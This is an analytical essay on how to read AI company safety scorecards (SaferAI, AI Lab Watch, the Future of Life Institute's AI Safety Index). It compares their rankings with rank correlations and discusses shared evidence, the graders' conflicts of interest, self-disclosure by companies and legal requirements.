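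The spread of marks on a criterion can also help show who produced a practice. Ten of the twelve companies got at least 50% for having a defined procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model. A shared cause, such as the Seoul commitments or imitation of the earliest frameworks, could explain that. G42 is the only company with a formal management committee for risk. All twelve had promised governments a framework at Seoul, so that promise alone cannot explain why only G42 has a committee. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so SaferAI may deserve some of the credit.

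### What SaferAI does not measure

SaferAI does not measure whether companies keep their commitments, so it would score a company too low if it had strong internal practices but a thin document, and too high if it made detailed promises but followed through poorly. SaferAI's example of poor follow-through is xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. xAI's framework was still a draft then, and it contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber evaluations. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version that August. SaferAI's mark for the final text would not reflect these events, which matter when deciding how much credit xAI deserves.

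SaferAI argues that it can read the documents at face value because its criteria cover things companies should make public. A low score means that the framework, as written, probably describes inadequate risk management, whatever happens inside the company. That is a fair reason to mark a company down, but it doesn't justify concluding that a safeguard doesn't exist. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers search for unexpected dangers instead of checking a fixed list. SaferAI hesitates to credit such work when the current framework omits it, because the company may have stopped doing it. No company got more than 10% for committing to look for new kinds of risk this way. A practice that a company adopted voluntarily years ago may therefore add little to its score.

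SaferAI also does not judge whether a described process is good. A company could score well for clear thresholds even if it set them so high that a dangerous model would never cross them. It could also promise outside audits, then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. To detect either problem, SaferAI says it would need internal documents and data on whether safeguards work.

SaferAI acknowledges that the marks also involve judgement. Evaluators can reasonably disagree over whether an ambiguous sentence deserves 25% or 50%. The researchers revised the marks until few disagreements remained, which makes the scores more consistent, but everyone who settled the disagreements belonged to the same team.

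SaferAI calls its criteria an aspirational benchmark because they draw on older industries, which have had far more time than AI companies to learn to manage risk. Earning a third of the available marks therefore doesn't mean failure the way it would in a school exam. Comparing companies with each other on the same criterion is more informative than comparing them with 100%.

### Seven categories of desirable actions

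On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman grouped his list of desirable actions into seven categories. He counted any public information, so a company could earn points for research or test results that don't appear in its framework.

| Category | Weight | What companies should do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | Test whether models have dangerous abilities, and prepare to check how they would behave in high-stakes situations |
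| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and subvert safety measures to gain power |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | Do and publish research on extreme risks, and help outside researchers |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | Prepare to stop catastrophic misuse by people who access models through the company's interface for developers |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | Prepare to protect models and code from the most capable cyber institutions |
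| Risk information sharing | 8% | Share information on incidents, risks and abilities |
| Planning | 6% | Plan for dangerous abilities arriving soon and safety proving difficult |

The weights reflect both how important an item is for safety at present and how much an outsider can learn from it. The 12% for security may therefore partly reflect how little companies reveal about it, and doesn't show that Stein-Perlman thought security mattered less than half as much as risk assessment. In a discussion of the original 2024 site, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he wrote that it was hard to capture the quality of companies' security with objective criteria and public information, and that he had put disclaimers about this in several places. He was also looking for criteria that would capture what was good about Google's security. A participant mentioned that Google uses physical login keys, which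 other companies don't do reliably, but was unsure what a good checklist would look like.

Several categories assess preparation for abilities that models might acquire later. The security category, for example, covers preparation for a time when AI greatly speeds up research and development. A score near zero means that Stein-Perlman saw little sign of that preparation, not that the company was easy to hack in July 2025.

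### Reproducing Anthropic's 27%

To get the overall score, multiply each category score by its weight and add the results. The last column does this for Anthropic, and the other columns give every company's category scores in the July 2025 table:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek | Anthropic's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
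| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 11.88 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.63 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% | 9.52 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.44 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.36 |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 2.80 |
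| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.84 |
| Overall | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% | 27.47 |

The same sum reproduces the other companies' scores, except that DeepSeek comes to 1.54 instead of 1. Rounding in its category scores is enough to explain the difference.

Almost four-fifths of Anthropic's points come from risk assessment and safety research. Scheming, misuse and security together carry 45% of the weight but add only 2.4 points to its score. Anthropic ranks first mainly because it tests its models and does and publishes research, so its rank is not evidence of strong protection against misuse or theft. Google DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic on scheming, security and planning.

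For companies lower in the table, one category can account for most of the score. About 3.9 of Meta's 4.6 points come from safety research, and about 2.2 of xAI's 2.9 come from sharing information. Deciding who deserves credit for xAI's 3% therefore mostly means finding out why xAI shared information about risk, which requires looking up the particular items under that heading. Readers could click any cell in the site's table to see the details behind it.

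### Stein-Perlman's doubts about his own numbers

AI Lab Watch stated that its weights and its scores on particular criteria were largely judgement calls, and that the criteria were not exhaustive because some important things are hard to measure. When Stein-Perlman announced the rebuilt site in May 2025, he said he didn't "feel great about the numbers". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, then, the site had so many numbers, since its presentation seemed to focus more on scores than on information.

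Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing or any existing substitute. He argued that they conveyed a lot of information that a more cautious design would lose, and said he knew of no good way to make them less prominent while keeping their value. A commenter called habryka, who had done some of the design, said that without the table readers would face a huge amount of prose. He said the scores help readers find the interesting parts, usually where companies differ most or where a score is unusually high or low.

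Another reader, Anders Lindström, called it silly to give a score based on guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. Many readers disagreed with his first comment, but three months later nobody in the thread had answered his question. It was a good question, because OpenAI scored 37% for boosting safety research in July, and the category description doesn't explain how a company at 37% differs from one at 50%. SaferAI partly answers the question for its own ratings by describing each of its seven marks in words. Readers can still use Stein-Perlman's percentages to rank companies roughly. The gap between Anthropic's 68% and Microsoft's 15% for research probably reflects a real difference, but the gap between OpenAI's 32% and Google DeepMind's 29% for risk assessment may not.

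A participant in the *Introducing AI Lab Watch* discussion raised a different objection, which more careful scoring would not fix. The original site rated OpenAI and Anthropic as the least bad companies based on their actions, but the participant thought their incentives and position in the industry were very bad for safety. A list of desirable actions gives a company credit for publishing excellent safety research, but doesn't deduct points if competing with it pushes other companies to release models sooner.

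## Checking whether the scorecards agree and are independent

All three publishers ranked Anthropic first. When people using different methods reach the same ranking, it is less likely to reflect one grader's taste. The agreement is more convincing if the rankings match closely and the graders worked from separate evidence.

### Comparing the rankings

Five companies appear in all three scorecards. The December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index is the best one to compare because its evidence cut-off, 8 November 2025, is close to SaferAI's. Stein-Perlman's table dates from July 2025.

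| Company | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1st) | 27% (1st) | 2.67 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) | 2.31 (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) | 2.08 (3rd) |
| Meta | 21% (3rd) | 5% (4th) | 1.10 (5th) |
| xAI | 16% (5th) | 3% (5th) | 1.17 (4th) |

The scorecards use different scales, so it makes more sense to compare ranks than scores. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two scorecards rank the companies in the same order, 0 when the rankings have no relationship, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. The formula is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies. With five companies, this simplifies to 1 − Σd² ÷ 20.

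OpenAI and Meta each differ by one place between the SaferAI and AI Lab Watch rankings, and Google DeepMind differs by two. The squared differences add up to 6, which gives a rank correlation of 0.7. The correlation is also 0.7 between SaferAI and the Index, and 0.8 between AI Lab Watch and the Index.

These figures are fairly high, but they cover only five companies. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those would match any given ranking at 0.7 or better. Two random rankings would therefore agree at 0.7 or better about 12% of the time, and at 0.8 or better about 7% of the time.

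Going through the companies two at a time is more informative. Of the ten possible pairs, the three publishers agree on seven. Each publisher is the odd one out on one of the others:

- SaferAI puts Meta above Google DeepMind.
- Stein-Perlman puts Google DeepMind above OpenAI.
- The Future of Life Institute puts xAI above Meta.

SaferAI's disagreement depends on a gap of one percentage point. If it had given Google DeepMind 22% instead of 20%, both of its correlations would have risen to 0.9. The Future of Life Institute's disagreement depends on a gap of 0.07 grade points, which its company survey might account for. According to the institute, xAI answered the survey for the December edition and Meta did not. Taking part is one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain, so under equal weights, raising that indicator from an F to an A would add 0.07 to a company's overall score.

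Meta answered the survey for the July 2026 edition and xAI did not, and Meta moved ahead of xAI, scoring 1.32 to xAI's 0.65. That gap is far too large for the survey to explain. With the July scores, the Index's correlation with each of the other two scorecards rises to 0.9. This is weaker support than it seems, because the July grades reflect events that neither SaferAI nor Stein-Perlman had seen. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI last updated its online ratings in July 2026, so comparing those ratings with the July grades would be fairer.

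### Why SaferAI puts Meta above Google DeepMind

Stelling and colleagues note this disagreement and attribute it to their focus on explicit commitments in companies' frameworks. Meta's framework describes scenarios that could lead to each catastrophic outcome the company wants to prevent, and SaferAI gave Meta 41% for this kind of risk modelling, the highest mark of the twelve companies. Meta also makes more detailed commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

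Other graders also count published research and the reports that accompany new models. On AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind scored 56% for safety research and 29% for risk assessment, while Meta scored 28% and 1%. These two categories account for about 70% of the gap between their overall scores. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the scorecards complement each other because they measure different things.

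That explains the difference from AI Lab Watch well, but it doesn't fully explain the difference from the Index. The Index has a domain for safety frameworks alone, with indicators taken from SaferAI, and its reviewers still graded Google DeepMind above Meta. The grades were C+ and D+ in December 2025, then C and C- in July 2026. Revisions to the frameworks may account for some of the July result, but the December reviewers were grading at nearly the same time as SaferAI, so the two groups seem to have judged similar documents differently.

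### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have had this problem for longer. Rating agencies score companies on their environmental, social and governance record, usually shortened to ESG, and often disagree. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six prominent agencies by mapping their methods onto a common set of categories. They then split the disagreement into three parts:

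| Source of disagreement | What differs between raters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How they assess the same attribute | 56% |
| Scope | Which attributes they include | 38% |
| Weight | How much each attribute counts | 6% |

In *Do Ratings of Firms Converge?* (2016), Chatterji, Durand, Levine and Touboul found surprisingly little agreement among six established raters of corporate social responsibility. The disagreement remained after they adjusted for the raters' different definitions of the term. They took this as a sign that the ratings did not reliably measure what they claimed to.

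The same split is useful for AI scorecards, although five companies are too few to estimate how much each cause contributes. Scope explains most of the difference between Meta's 21% from SaferAI and its 5% from Stein-Perlman, whose scorecard gave Meta's framework little chance to offset its thin record on testing. Measurement probably explains more of the disagreement over frameworks. In December the Index's reviewers gave Google DeepMind and Anthropic the same C+ for their frameworks, while SaferAI gave Anthropic 34% and Google DeepMind 20%. The reviewers may also have weighted the indicators differently from SaferAI, but nobody outside the panel can separate the effects of weighting and measurement.

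Weights have little effect on most of the rankings. If all seven AI Lab Watch categories counted equally, Anthropic would score about 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, the same order as before. Meta and xAI would tie at about 4%. But weights can decide a close result. In SaferAI's ratings, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta if risk treatment counted for a third instead of a quarter and the other three dimensions split the rest equally.

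Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall view of a firm influences the marks they give it in specific categories. The same could happen in the Index, where a reviewer may grade the same company in several domains. In December 2025 Anthropic had the best score in every domain. It may have been better in all of them, or reviewers who already thought well of it may have graded it more generously. SaferAI, by contrast, placed OpenAI ahead of Anthropic in two of its four dimensions. The institute could test for a rater effect by comparing the grades of reviewers who graded one domain with those of reviewers who graded several.

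In a later article with the same title, Berg argued that ESG ratings will keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome. A credit rating can be tested against whether the borrower repays. AI safety ratings have no equivalent test, particularly for catastrophes that have not happened. Agreement between raters is therefore one of the few checks available, and it is useful only if the raters are independent.

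### Evidence that the scorecards share

The scorecards come from three publishers but are not fully independent. For the Safety Frameworks domain of the Index, SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute its indicators and the evidence behind its own ratings. The institute's reviewers did all the scoring, so SaferAI's ratings did not pass directly into the Index. But if SaferAI missed a relevant passage in a company's framework, the reviewers might have missed it too.

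In the Existential Safety domain, the institute used AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research, adding newer papers and companies that Stein-Perlman had not covered. A company's published research could therefore raise its score on both scorecards through the same list, and a reader who treated the two scores as independent confirmation would count that research twice.

SaferAI also used Stein-Perlman's work. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for their claim that Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework. If Stein-Perlman was wrong about this, they would be too. Before treating a claim as confirmed because two scorecards make it, a reader should trace each scorecard's version back to the company document or test result behind it.

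However, shared inputs do not seem to have produced the overall ranking. Safety Frameworks counts for a sixth of the Index, and the research indicator for about 4% under equal weights. Without Safety Frameworks and the domain containing the research indicator, the other four letter grades from December 2025 average 2.93 for Anthropic, 2.50 for OpenAI and 2.00 for Google DeepMind. The top three stay in the same order, and Meta and xAI, which were already close, tie at 1.00.

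The scorecards also overlap in a more basic way, because all three publishers depend heavily on what companies write about themselves. The best separate evidence is in the Index's Current Harms domain, which includes safety benchmarks built by outside research groups. In December its grades were C+ for Anthropic, C for Google DeepMind, C- for OpenAI, D+ for Meta and F for xAI, the same order as on AI Lab Watch. This agreement supports the general ranking better than a second reading of the same framework would. It doesn't show who deserves credit for a model's behaviour, since a company may have trained its model to meet a legal requirement.

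### The graders' own interests

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute described the December reviewers as an independent panel of experts. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), its president, Max Tegmark, invited the panel for the first edition, and the institute favoured academics and non-profit leaders "to minimize potential conflicts of interest". That protects the grades from the companies' influence but does not make them independent of the institute, which also decides which indicators to include and gathers most of the evidence.

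The clearest case is the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement and within weeks was counting endorsement of it as an indicator in its Index, so a company can lose marks for declining to support its grader's campaign. The effect on the overall score is small, at most about 0.07 grade points under equal weights, and reviewers can ignore the indicator. If no company endorsed the statement, the indicator could not have changed the ranking much.

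Including this indicator is defensible, because a company that says superintelligence could be catastrophic but won't support any limit on building it reveals something about its priorities. But signing a statement expresses a policy position and doesn't make any model safer. Somebody using the Index to decide who produced a safeguard should leave this indicator out. They should also ignore whether a company answered the institute's survey, although the answers may contain useful evidence.

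SaferAI's conflict of interest concerns G42, which came third in its ratings. When G42 (2025) published its framework that February, it credited METR and SaferAI with helping to shape its governance and its strategies for reducing risk. Governance was G42's best dimension, and its score of 38% was second only to Anthropic's 49%. If SaferAI had averaged only the other three dimensions, G42 would have fallen from third to fifth.

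This could happen even if SaferAI did not grade G42 generously. Advice from people who think a framework should include a risk committee and outside audits would tend to produce a framework that scores well on both. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role in two footnotes, and readers who suspect favouritism can use the published reasons for the scores to compare G42's text with a competitor's. These safeguards are useful, but a grader who had no part in writing the framework would be better.

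SaferAI's involvement also makes the 54% peer ceiling weaker evidence that companies would come up with such commitments on their own. G42 earned two of the 90% marks behind that ceiling, for its risk committee and its yearly external audit, and those marks show that a company was willing to adopt the commitments with outside help. G42 deserves credit for accepting the advice and putting its name to the result, and SaferAI and METR probably deserve some for the content. Dividing the credit further would require seeing the drafts.

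Stein-Perlman had no institution's position to defend, but he wrote on AI Lab Watch that he was worried about powerful AI causing an existential catastrophe, and he chose his criteria and weights accordingly. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI also focus on catastrophic risks, though the institute grades some present-day harms as well. So the three graders who agree have similar concerns. A grader who cared most about discrimination or the treatment of workers might rank the same five companies differently.

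## Allowing for evidence that companies supply themselves

All three scorecards depend heavily on self-disclosure, which is evidence that a company publishes or supplies about itself without outside verification. A company benefits when its safeguards look good, and it chooses which ones to describe. Anyone using a grade to assign credit therefore needs to know how much of the evidence came from the company and what the company might have left out.

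### Where the evidence comes from

Everything behind SaferAI's percentages is self-disclosure, since it reads only companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute uses the widest mix of evidence:

| Origin | Examples in the July 2026 Index | Who decides what reviewers can see |
|---|---|---|
| Company documents | System cards, research papers, frameworks, blog posts, executives' interviews and testimony | The company |
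| Survey answers | Replies about outside testing, internal use of models and emergency plans | The company |
| Outside benchmarks | Two Stanford safety benchmarks, TrustLLM and the Center for AI Safety's tests | The researchers who run the benchmark |
| Journalism and court cases | Lawsuits over suicides, reports of military use | Reporters, litigants and their sources |
| Whistleblowers and other staff | Complaints of retaliation or suppressed dissent | The employee |

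Sometimes a company couldn't supply the evidence even if it wanted to. According to the institute, when an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the system had been used.

Outside testing is harder to classify. The tests reported in a system card may be independent, but the company usually writes the account of them. OpenAI told the institute that it had no financial ties to METR or to the American and British governments' AI testing bodies. That statement did not cover Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio, which all tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI also has the final say over what its system cards include, and testers need its approval to publish the results of pre-release tests. Google DeepMind likewise decides what goes into its model cards.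 It pays its outside testers, though it says the payment does not depend on their conclusions.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". A false claim in a system card could therefore raise a grade unless a journalist, an employee or an outside test contradicted it. The institute also finds it difficult to distinguish a company that does little safety work from one that discloses little of it.

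### What the survey adds

The institute emailed its company survey on 20 April 2026. The form has 34 questions, the number given in its instructions, although the institute's description of its method gives 35. Its four parts cover whistleblowing (16 questions), outside testing (six), internal use of models (three), and safety practices and teams (nine). Most questions are multiple choice, and a company can skip any of them. The institute publishes the answers in full, so it asks companies not to include confidential information.

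Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied to the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said in the NDTV report that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times". Replying is itself an indicator, so a company can gain a little by replying, whatever its answers.

The most useful answers are the unflattering ones. The survey asked whether companies had released the same version of their latest flagship model that they had put through final safety tests. Google DeepMind ticked the option for having changed the model after testing and described every change in its documentation. But it commented that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the model card summary did not mention. It added that its full reports give more detail, such as the one for Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considers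 its last new flagship for these purposes.

OpenAI disclosed that its staff were using its model widely before outsiders finished testing it. The institute then recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before releasing models broadly within the company. It also wrote that only OpenAI disclosed the timing of outside tests, although the institute's own table of answers includes a second company's reply that outside tests came first.

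Flattering answers need more support. One respondent ticked all five emergency measures on the form, including a tested ability to roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and a live drill in the past year. The respondent was probably Z.ai, since the institute lists "incident-response infrastructure" among that company's achievements. The form invites companies to link to public documents but doesn't require proof. Z.ai may well have run the drill, but a ticked box is weak evidence that it did.

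Readers should also check which model each answer is about. The form's section on outside testing lists GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the current frontier models, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered about GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### How reviewers treated silence

Companies that disclosed little usually received low grades. In Risk Assessment, the institute found "little to no substance to assess" at the companies below xAI, all of which received an F. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), published when the institute released the December 2025 edition, attributed the gap between the leaders and the rest partly to "limited disclosure", along with weak evidence of systematic safety processes and uneven testing. The grades combine these causes, so a reader can't tell how many points a company lost because of weak practices and how many because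 of limited disclosure.

Openness could also count against a company. Reviewers considered outside testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind less independent because the companies compensated testers, which both had discussed in their survey answers. But the institute criticised other companies for revealing too little about their testers' independence and freedom to publish. There is no published rule for how much an unfavourable answer should count against a company compared with no answer.

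A company can also reply to the survey but leave out the difficult part. Google DeepMind said its safety framework was fully in place, and Z.ai had no published framework. Of the other three respondents, one said implementation was in progress and two said it was substantially complete. Companies that gave the latter answer were asked to name the missing elements, but the published table contains no list from either, so counting their replies as full participation would be generous.

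### How self-disclosure misplaces credit

A company gets little or no credit for good practices it keeps private, because reviewers cannot judge the quality of a plan they have not seen. One survey respondent had an internal plan for keeping highly advanced AI controllable but had not published it, explaining that the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained. If a law later forced the company to publish the plan, an observer might credit legislators with creating it, when they deserved credit only for its disclosure.

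Companies could reasonably object that scorecards miss their internal work. OpenAI came close to saying this when it used the survey's final text box to describe its security work, including a bug bounty and a grant programme, as useful context for evaluators. The objection is strongest for security, where publishing details could help an attacker. The institute says it cannot assess companies' spending on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because companies rarely disclose it. The objection is much weaker for governance, since a company can say who has the authority to stop a release without helping an attacker.

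Companies can get too much credit for promises they break. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, so anyone who counted the commitment as a practice would credit xAI with something it failed to do. Stelling and colleagues add that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations. They argue that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company does more or less than it documents. Outsiders have the same problem with Google DeepMind's claim that its framework is "fully implemented and operational", because reviewers noted that the framework has "no formal audit".

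Companies with large publication budgets can look like the originators of practices that others developed first. Stelling and colleagues stopped counting system cards and research papers partly because some companies publish far more than others, which could favour the larger ones. The Index and AI Lab Watch both count published safety research. Suppose a small developer finds a better way to monitor its models but never writes it up, and a year later a large company publishes a paper on the same method. The large company would get the points, although the small developer had the idea first. A publication date shows only that a practice existed by then. Counting only frameworks reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a company with more policy staff can write a more detailed framework.

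### Documents that only a regulator sees

Scorecards can also miss safeguards that a law produced. Stelling and colleagues explain that the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to supply their frameworks to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI. Graders would have access to a framework published under California's SB 53 but might not have access to one written for the EU, so scorecards could make European law look less effective than it is.

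Mistral is the clearest case. It received an F for Safety Frameworks in July 2026, and Stelling and colleagues name it among six companies that promised at Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so. But Mistral has also signed the EU Code, so it may have given the AI Office a framework that no grader has read. The duty to submit one applies to models that pose what the EU AI Act calls systemic risk, so whether Mistral has filed one may depend on whether any of its models fall into that class. Before concluding that Mistral has no framework, a reader must check with the company or the AI Office.

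If Mistral has filed a framework, it broke its public promise but has a safeguard, and EU law probably deserves much of the credit for it. If it hasn't, there is no framework to credit to anyone. In either case, the F is a fair grade for Mistral's public record.

Something similar can happen with a public document. In December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework", whose title suggests that Anthropic wrote it to meet legal duties. SaferAI graded Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead because the policy was more comprehensive, so a safeguard described only in the compliance framework would not have raised Anthropic's 34% score.

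The Future of Life Institute told its reviewers that Chinese rules require algorithm filings, security assessments before deployment and logs of where training data came from. It also suggested that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things of them. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai may therefore have done safety work for the state that they never described publicly. Such unpublished work is unlikely to explain their F grades in Risk Assessment, though. That domain covers tests for dangerous abilities, which the filings probably don't include because, according to the institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks.

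### Studies of what companies disclose

Two research groups have measured disclosure more directly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025) examined promises that companies made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed the eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

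The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, or 76%. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, then Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, and those from September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The study can't show whether they are right, because it did not measure what the companies were doing before they signed. If they are, the White House deserves less credit for those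 practices than readers might infer from the scores. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report within about six months of making a commitment, partly to show whether it changed what they did.

Most companies scored 0% on protecting model weights, but this doesn't establish that they broke their promises or left their models unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and the researchers acknowledge that publishing details of security can weaken it.

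The paper also gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the summary and 23% in the results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among the companies with 0% and the table of scores lists at 100%. Anyone citing the average should say which figure they used, and anyone crediting Palantir with strong security should look up the evidence behind its score.

High scores can mislead too. Fourteen of the 16 companies got 100% for watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated content, even though only eight make models that produce sound or images. The researchers gave the others the points because the promise did not apply to them, so those points are not evidence of a safeguard.

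Companies also claimed more than their documents supported. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme without saying that the programme covered its AI systems. A company's announcement that it has kept a promise is a reason to read the underlying document rather than rely on the announcement.

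Stanford CRFM's December 2025 transparency index measures disclosure itself, including what companies reveal about training data, their models and the models' effects after release. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The mean score was 41, down 17 points from 2024, but the researchers had also made several indicators stricter, so companies may not have become that much more secretive.

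The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a transparency report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers gathered the evidence themselves for six of the 13 companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Mistral lost 37 points in the year it stopped preparing its own report. Anthropic also stopped but lost fewer than ten, so not preparing a report probably doesn't explain all of Mistral's drop.

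A company can do comparatively well on safety while revealing little about its models. OpenAI and Google earned no points in the part of the transparency index that covers basic facts such as a model's size and architecture, yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind came second and third in the AI Safety Index. IBM, by contrast, scored 95 for transparency but only 53% on the White House commitments a year earlier. A company's openness about how it builds a model is a poor guide to whether it has a particular safeguard.

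### Testing a single score

A reader should ask the questions below before using a score to assign credit. The right-hand column applies them to the emergency measures that probably helped Z.ai's grades.

| Question | Z.ai's emergency measures |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the evidence? | Probably Z.ai, by ticking boxes in the survey |
| Has anyone outside the company confirmed it? | The survey doesn't require confirmation, so a reader would have to look for a test report, an audit or press coverage |
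| Would the company gain from saying it? | Yes, which makes the claim weaker evidence than an admission of a fault |
| Does it describe a promise or something the company did? | Something it did, since the options specify a drill and a successful rollback test in the past 12 months |
| Could the company have told a regulator more than the public? | Possibly, so Chinese filings are worth checking |
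| Does the evidence show when the practice began? | No, because a drill in the past year may not have been the first |

On this evidence, Z.ai probably claims to have emergency measures. To credit Z.ai with introducing them, a reader would need a dated internal plan or a record of the drill, and would also need to check whether a Chinese regulator had asked for either.

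## Sorting the indicators by what the law required

Z.ai may have run its emergency drill because a Chinese regulator asked for one, and its grades would be the same either way. A reader can reduce this uncertainty by recording what the law required for each indicator before giving anyone credit. Legal requirements vary by company and change over time, so each record covers one company on one date.

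### The coding procedure

Choose a company and a date, then ask four questions about each indicator:

1. **Which jurisdictions matter?** Look at where the company is based and where it offers its models. Anthropic has to follow Californian law and, because it sells in Europe, the EU AI Act.
2. **Does the law cover this company?** SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations and applies no revenue test, so its rules can reach companies that SB 53 doesn't.
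3. **Was the duty in force on that date?** A bill that no governor has signed doesn't count, however likely it is to pass.
4. **Does the duty match the indicator?** Imagine a company that does the bare minimum the law demands. If it would still lack the practice that the indicator describes, the law doesn't require that practice.

The answers lead to one of five codes:

| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
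| Required | A duty in force on that date covers the company and matches the indicator |
| Enacted but not yet in force | The duty covers the company and matches, but starts later |
| Voluntary way of meeting a duty | The law sets a general duty, and official guidance gives the practice as one way to meet it |
| Pledge made to a government | No law requires the practice, but the company promised it to governments or supplied it at their invitation |
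| No official request | None of the above |

If two codes fit an indicator, the one higher in the table applies, and the other is recorded with its date. Anthropic's safety framework was required by law in June 2026, but Anthropic had promised governments one in 2024 and published its first in 2023. A reader who recorded only "required" would miss that the framework came before the law.

"Required" means only that the law compels some version of the practice. A company can satisfy SB 53 with a thin framework and still get a poor grade for it.

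### The count for Anthropic

These are the codes for Anthropic on 3 June 2026, the last day of evidence for the July edition of the AI Safety Index:

| Code | Count | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Required | 7 | Dangerous capability evaluations; risk analysis and evaluation; risk treatment; risk governance; internal monitoring and control; whistleblowing policy quality; serious incident reporting |
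| Enacted but not yet in force | 1 | Watermarking |
| Voluntary way of meeting a duty | 7 | Elicitation; human uplift trials; external testing before release; bug bounties; protecting safeguards from fine-tuning; risk identification; signing the EU Code of Practice |
| Pledge made to a government | 2 | G7 Hiroshima reporting; Seoul commitments |
| No official request | 20 | Independent review of evaluations; four sets of safety benchmarks; user privacy; major incidents; military use; existential safety strategy; technical safety research; support for outside research; company structure; whistleblowing policy transparency; whistleblowing track record; system prompts; behaviour specification; the institute's survey; the superintelligence statement; extreme-risk engagement; policy engagement |

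More than half of the indicators had no official request behind them, but the share varied widely by domain. In Safety Frameworks, the law required three of the four indicators, and the EU Code describes a way to do the fourth. In Current Harms, seven of the nine had no official request. A good grade for safety frameworks in mid-2026 is therefore weaker evidence that a company acts unprompted than the same grade would have been in 2024.

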